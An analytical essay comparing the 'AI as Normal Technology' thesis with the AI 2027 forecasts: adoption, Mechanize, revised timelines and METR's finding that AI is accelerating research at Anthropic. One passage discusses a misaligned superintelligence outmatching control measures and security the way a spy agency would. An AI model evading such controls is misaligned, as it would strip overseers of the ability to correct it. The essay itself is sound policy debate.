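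AI as Normal Technology favours resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Governments could fund early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers and encourage those who defend computer networks to use AI. The paper rejects nonproliferation, which means restricting who can build powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. It argues that nonproliferation is unenforceable because so many organisations know how to train capable models, and that it would make society dependent on a few companies, so that one flaw could affect everyone. It also objects to limiting people's freedom on the basis of risk estimates that reasonable people can reject.

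AI as Normal Technology concedes that the risks of normal technology and the risks of superintelligence call for conflicting policies. Releasing models openly spreads power and helps defenders if AI is normal technology, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper recommends proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

### Alexander's reply and the September answer

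Scott Alexander responded for the AI 2027 team in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals still lacked a good sepsis predictor, but 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions.

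Narayanan and Kapoor discussed the speed of adoption in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, and argued that having access to AI is not the same as using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

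Here the two sides do address the same question, and better data could settle part of it. Figures as far apart as 76% and 12% probably measure different things. The doctors Alexander describes type in a treatment plan and ask the AI whether they have missed anything. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of much the same practice, because even an unreliable AI can catch mistakes. The two sides disagree mainly about how much this changes medicine.

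Alexander's better argument concerns who has to adopt AI for *AI 2027* to come true. He and his co-authors were thinking mainly of AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation, have expert staff and already use their own latest models, so the history of sepsis tools and factories is a poor guide to how they will adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation of AI research to increase gradually, without a sudden moment of self-improvement. Alexander answered that exponential growth is also gradual but can still be very fast. As evidence of military adoption, Alexander cites $800 million in Defense Department contracts with four AI companies, but Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

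In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI can't overcome the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems by recursively improving itself. A better model would still need people's consent to test drugs on them. This is a good argument about the wider economy, but it is less convincing about takeoff, because the loop in *AI 2027* runs inside one company and needs mostly computing power, data and software experiments. They don't show that those inputs would run short before AI became dangerous. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

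Alexander also expects a superintelligence to remove some external bottlenecks by influencing the officials responsible for them. The prediction about persuasion is therefore relevant to this dispute too, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because an official may have good reasons to approve what an AI proposes.

Alexander pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. He argued that self-driving cars took much longer because AI needed far more data, and that developers may well reduce that need. This undermines the claim that AI must always learn slowly, but learning is only part of the delay. Fatal accidents are rare, so a company has to log a great many miles to show that its car causes fewer of them, however quickly the car learned. More efficient learning would help least where regulators require that kind of proof.

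Alexander saw no reason why today's best humans should mark the limit of forecasting or persuasion. He suggested that people in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later found "superforecasters" who did better, and the forecasting site Metaculus improved on individuals by combining their predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never thought human performance was fixed, and that people improve by mastering new tools, including AI.

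That is consistent with their essay, but it makes the prediction harder to test. A team that can consult the best AI should rarely do worse than the AI alone, since it can copy the AI's answers. The original prediction mentions only simple automated tools, so a fair test would limit the human team to those tools.

The dispute over control stems from the same disagreement about ability. Alexander accepted control as a way to gain time while AI is close to human level. But he argued that ordinary computer security protects people from criminals with limited resources, while a hostile superintelligence would be more like a determined intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent security and still worry about whether their own employees are loyal. The defences Narayanan and Kapoor propose look reasonable if AI never greatly surpasses people who use AI, but inadequate otherwise.

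He also objected to Narayanan and Kapoor calling catastrophic misalignment "speculative", which they do because further research might show that the true risk is zero. He recalled that in early March 2020 some people dismissed the possibility of a coronavirus pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. The comparison is a good warning against waiting for certainty, but it is a weaker objection to the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since most of them would be useful whether or not the risk is real.

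### The founders of Mechanize

The founders of Mechanize also expected full automation to take decades, but they wanted to speed it up. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil had all worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, which Besiroglu co-founded in 2022. When they announced Mechanize, they said they aimed to enable "the full automation of the economy" by building simulated workplaces in which AI models can learn to do people's jobs.

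According to the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle, Mechanize uses these simulations to give a model tasks, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug, then grades the results and uses the grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. The founders also wanted to cover interruptions, coordination with other people and long tasks without clear criteria for success. Such work is hard to grade. *AI 2027*'s forecasters had listed several of the same abilities as ones AI still lacked.

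Mechanize's founders called their potential market "absurdly large". They put total wages at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025). AI companies could expect to collect much less than this because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the price of a task tends to fall sharply once a machine can do it.

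The announcement drew immediate criticism. Holly Elmore, the director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor to the cause of protecting the world from powerful AI. Others were concerned about Epoch, whose forecasts were useful partly because people trusted its independence. One critic took the news as near confirmation that Epoch's research had contributed directly to the development of more powerful models. The founders' next job gave readers a reason to ask whether their earlier work was biased, though it doesn't prove that it was.

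Dyos also quotes Besiroglu's answer to fears about wages, which he expected to rise because people would be more valuable in roles that AI can't perform. It is hard to see what those roles would be if Mechanize succeeded in automating all work. Besiroglu added that people receive rents, dividends and welfare payments. That is true, but such income would help only those who own assets or whose governments support them.

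The founders of Mechanize thought full automation could take 10 to 30 years, according to *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, which summarises their interview with the New York Times. They bet that most of AI's value would come from ordinary labour, and much less from what they called "geniuses in a data center". In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has invested in Mechanize, Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that AI could cause a rapid takeoff by improving software alone.

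Unlike the *AI 2027* team, Mechanize's founders expect the largest gains to come from automating the many jobs outside AI research, which takes longer.

The founders of Mechanize agree with Narayanan and Kapoor more about dates than about the outcome. Mechanize aims to make human labour unnecessary, and its founders predict explosive economic growth as a result. Its co-founder Besiroglu wants a fully automated economy as soon as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep working, increasingly as supervisors of AI, and want institutions to preserve that role.

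Mechanize has so far concentrated on software. It sells its training environments to leading AI companies, according to Built In's *Mechanize Inc*. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* lists 30 to 50 employees and a $9.1 million investment, announced on 24 April 2026, that valued the company at $500 million. Better coding environments help AI companies train the kind of model that starts the takeoff in *AI 2027*. If the founders are wrong to doubt a software-only takeoff, their products could help cause one.

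## How the April 2025 forecasts were revised and tested

### The joint statement of November 2025

In July 2025 a Washington think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, held a two-day workshop where people from both sides looked for a strong disagreement about the next few years and were surprised not to find one. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who attended, then drafted a joint statement for the two groups to revise. The result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), was published that November.

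The statement uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both groups expect AI to be a normal technology until about the time strong AGI arrives, because people can move to other work as AI takes over particular tasks. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it that soon, because they think developers can't build it in a laboratory and would need slow feedback from the real world.

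Both groups thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. A system can do well on average and still make rare mistakes that no travel agent would make.

Benchmark scores can't settle the dispute because the two groups disagree about what they show. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen treat RE-Bench and METR's larger set of software tasks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a high score shows that a job is easy to automate, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. They would consider their view to have failed if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade.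 That test is clear, but its result would come too late to serve as a warning. The two groups told Asterisk, the magazine that published the statement, that they were still working on measures that would give an earlier answer.

The two sides agreed more easily on policy. Both want independent audits, whistleblower protection, and governments that watch for rapid AI progress companies are keeping secret. Both would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen consider alignment much more important, because they expect other controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman.

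### Later dates, then earlier ones

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since April 2025 and has changed the milestones. It replaced the superhuman coder with a similar milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI so useful for programming that an AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. The table gives median dates except in the last row.

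| Published | Milestone | Earlier forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031, Larsen 2031 | Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035, Larsen 2033 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 2027 to 2028 (old model) | 2032 (new model) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
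| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

The three authors attributed the later dates they gave in November 2025 to events since April and to work on their model. They published the new model in December, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old model's, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research much less before coding was fully automated. This change in the model affected their views more than new evidence about AI did. Kokotajlo still intuitively expected an earlier date, but he mostly deferred to the model.

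The new model also treats "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, separately from coding. In its fastest simulations, better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI's abilities quicker than the last. In others, good ideas become harder to find, and progress slows until the company gets more computing power. After adjusting the results for influences outside the model, Lifland gave superintelligence a 30% chance of following the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance of following within three.

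The dates moved earlier again in April 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had improved at coding faster than they had expected. METR had revised its set of tasks, and the newest models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

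Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which would take a little over six months at his new rate. His judgement of Opus 4.6 may therefore account for about a third of his 18-month revision.

By August the project had found a method that avoids having to guess the necessary time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. If uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, the time until an automated coder arrives is

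t = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and d is the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's values were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d, which give about 21 months, or May 2028.

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff had estimated an average uplift of 4 in April, but METR (2026) had judged an earlier survey of the staff to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other values, a starting uplift of 4 gives September 2027, and 1.2 gives May 2029.

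The uplift method, the old time-horizon method and a third method based on AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates. This made the authors somewhat more confident, but they changed their forecasts only a little. Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder still ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The authors assumed in all these forecasts that companies would go as fast as they technically could, so a deliberate slowdown would delay the milestones without showing that the authors had misjudged the technology.

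### How closely events followed the scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, also checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantitative prediction, they compared the actual pace of change with the scenario's. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, so changes that take 13 months in the scenario would take 20 months in reality. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions, such as AI agents being impressive but unreliable, were on schedule.

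The individual results varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve that the project had circulated.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
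- OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario.

The 65% figure depends partly on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined these results. They averaged within categories first, and different ways of doing so gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions directly gave 75%, and the median of those predictions was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the direct average a worse measure. They were also grading their own predictions, though they published the full list with outcomes.

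Progress was much slower in AI's speed-up of AI research, the part of the scenario that matters most for takeoff. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. The authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so their figure for the end of that year was close to the scenario's starting figure.

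At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved that period to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly. By July 2026 more data had come in, and a preliminary analysis raised the overall pace to about 75%. In August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

### METR's study of Anthropic

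Three months later, the speed-up of AI research no longer looked far behind the forecast. METR had sent a small team to Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's work. The team studied internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

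The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

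Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derived a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI from METR's estimates. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same figure. Progress was 1.9 times the old rate, and attributing 80% of the 0.9 increase to AI gives a speed-up of 1.72. The scenario doesn't reach this AI-driven speed-up until about five months later, so reality is ahead of it on this measure, even though the authors had put overall progress behind the scenario in August.

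The result surprised them. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the most aggressive forecast of the group, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, and extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026, the median was February 2027. That last result deserves the least weight, because the model had given such an acceleration a very low probability and they could not firmly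 explain why the model was wrong. Not all of the simpler methods depend on that model, but most of them assume that a recent and uncertain trend will continue.

A doubling of overall progress also implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

1. AI improves through better software and through more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the software, software progress must be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widened this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimates.
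2. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the necessary speed-up to perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits the calculation, although their earlier estimates were poor evidence. In the calculation, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles overall progress because a shortage of computing power holds research back. AI's abilities could still improve very quickly if the gain in labour keeps growing.

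The public evidence for all this is limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, its contribution would be about 1.3 rather than 1.7. METR explained the drop to 1.4 by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

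Many of the benchmark tasks also have clear answers, so the index may overstate progress on open-ended research. Some of the recent acceleration may have come from new reasoning models rather than from AI's help with research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of progress had sped up, apparently because reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others.

Anthropic, which has seen the missing evidence, told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. This supports METR's conclusion, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to emphasise rapid progress.

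Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But a doubling in speed doesn't by itself show that a superhuman AI researcher is close. AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them, and a superhuman AI researcher would have to work without their guidance. Tests of whether models can invent research methods they haven't seen would be better evidence about 2027 than another rise in benchmark scores.

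Even some people who expect rapid progress thought the November forecast went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

### Checking the predictions on forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are harder to check than a predicted date. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they thought skilled people were already near the limit of how accurate such forecasts can be. A clear and lasting AI lead over such teams would count against both the prediction and the reason for it. The result of a contest between AI and individual forecasters would be weaker evidence.

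The prediction about persuasion covers only getting people to act against their own interests. A direct test would measure whether AI is better than a skilled fraudster at persuading people to hand over money they want to keep, and researchers can't easily run that test without harming someone.

### Users, hours and money

The number of AI users has grown very quickly. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, up from over 800 million a year earlier. But these figures don't distinguish occasional users from constant ones.

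Some groups do use AI intensively. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average, they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers, some of whom work for Google, concluded that the delay had moved to later stages such as testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this pattern, though the time saved is already large for a technology that few scientists used four years ago.

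Revenue is a rough measure of AI's economic weight, since it reflects what customers spend on AI rather than how much more they produce. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, it would take in about $68 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of one percent of the $60 trillion that the founders of Mechanize estimated the world pays in wages. That amount is consistent with slow economic change, but if revenue keeps growing this fast for several more years, it would be consistent with much faster change.

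Narayanan and Kapoor continue to defend their framework. In a July 2026 speech to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He acknowledged that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, but argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expected people to do radically different jobs with AI's help.

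Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took a similar position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects. They call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than AI's abilities do. They also want evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement, which the 2025 essay had hardly discussed.

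The exception makes the framework harder to refute, because rapid change after a discontinuity would not count against it. It also narrows the disagreement, since the AI Futures Project expects such a discontinuity, probably beginning in 2027. Narayanan's claim about jobs is more useful to test, because it applies even if AI companies automate their own research. If they did and most other workplaces still took many years to change, he would have been right about diffusion and the AI Futures Project right about research.
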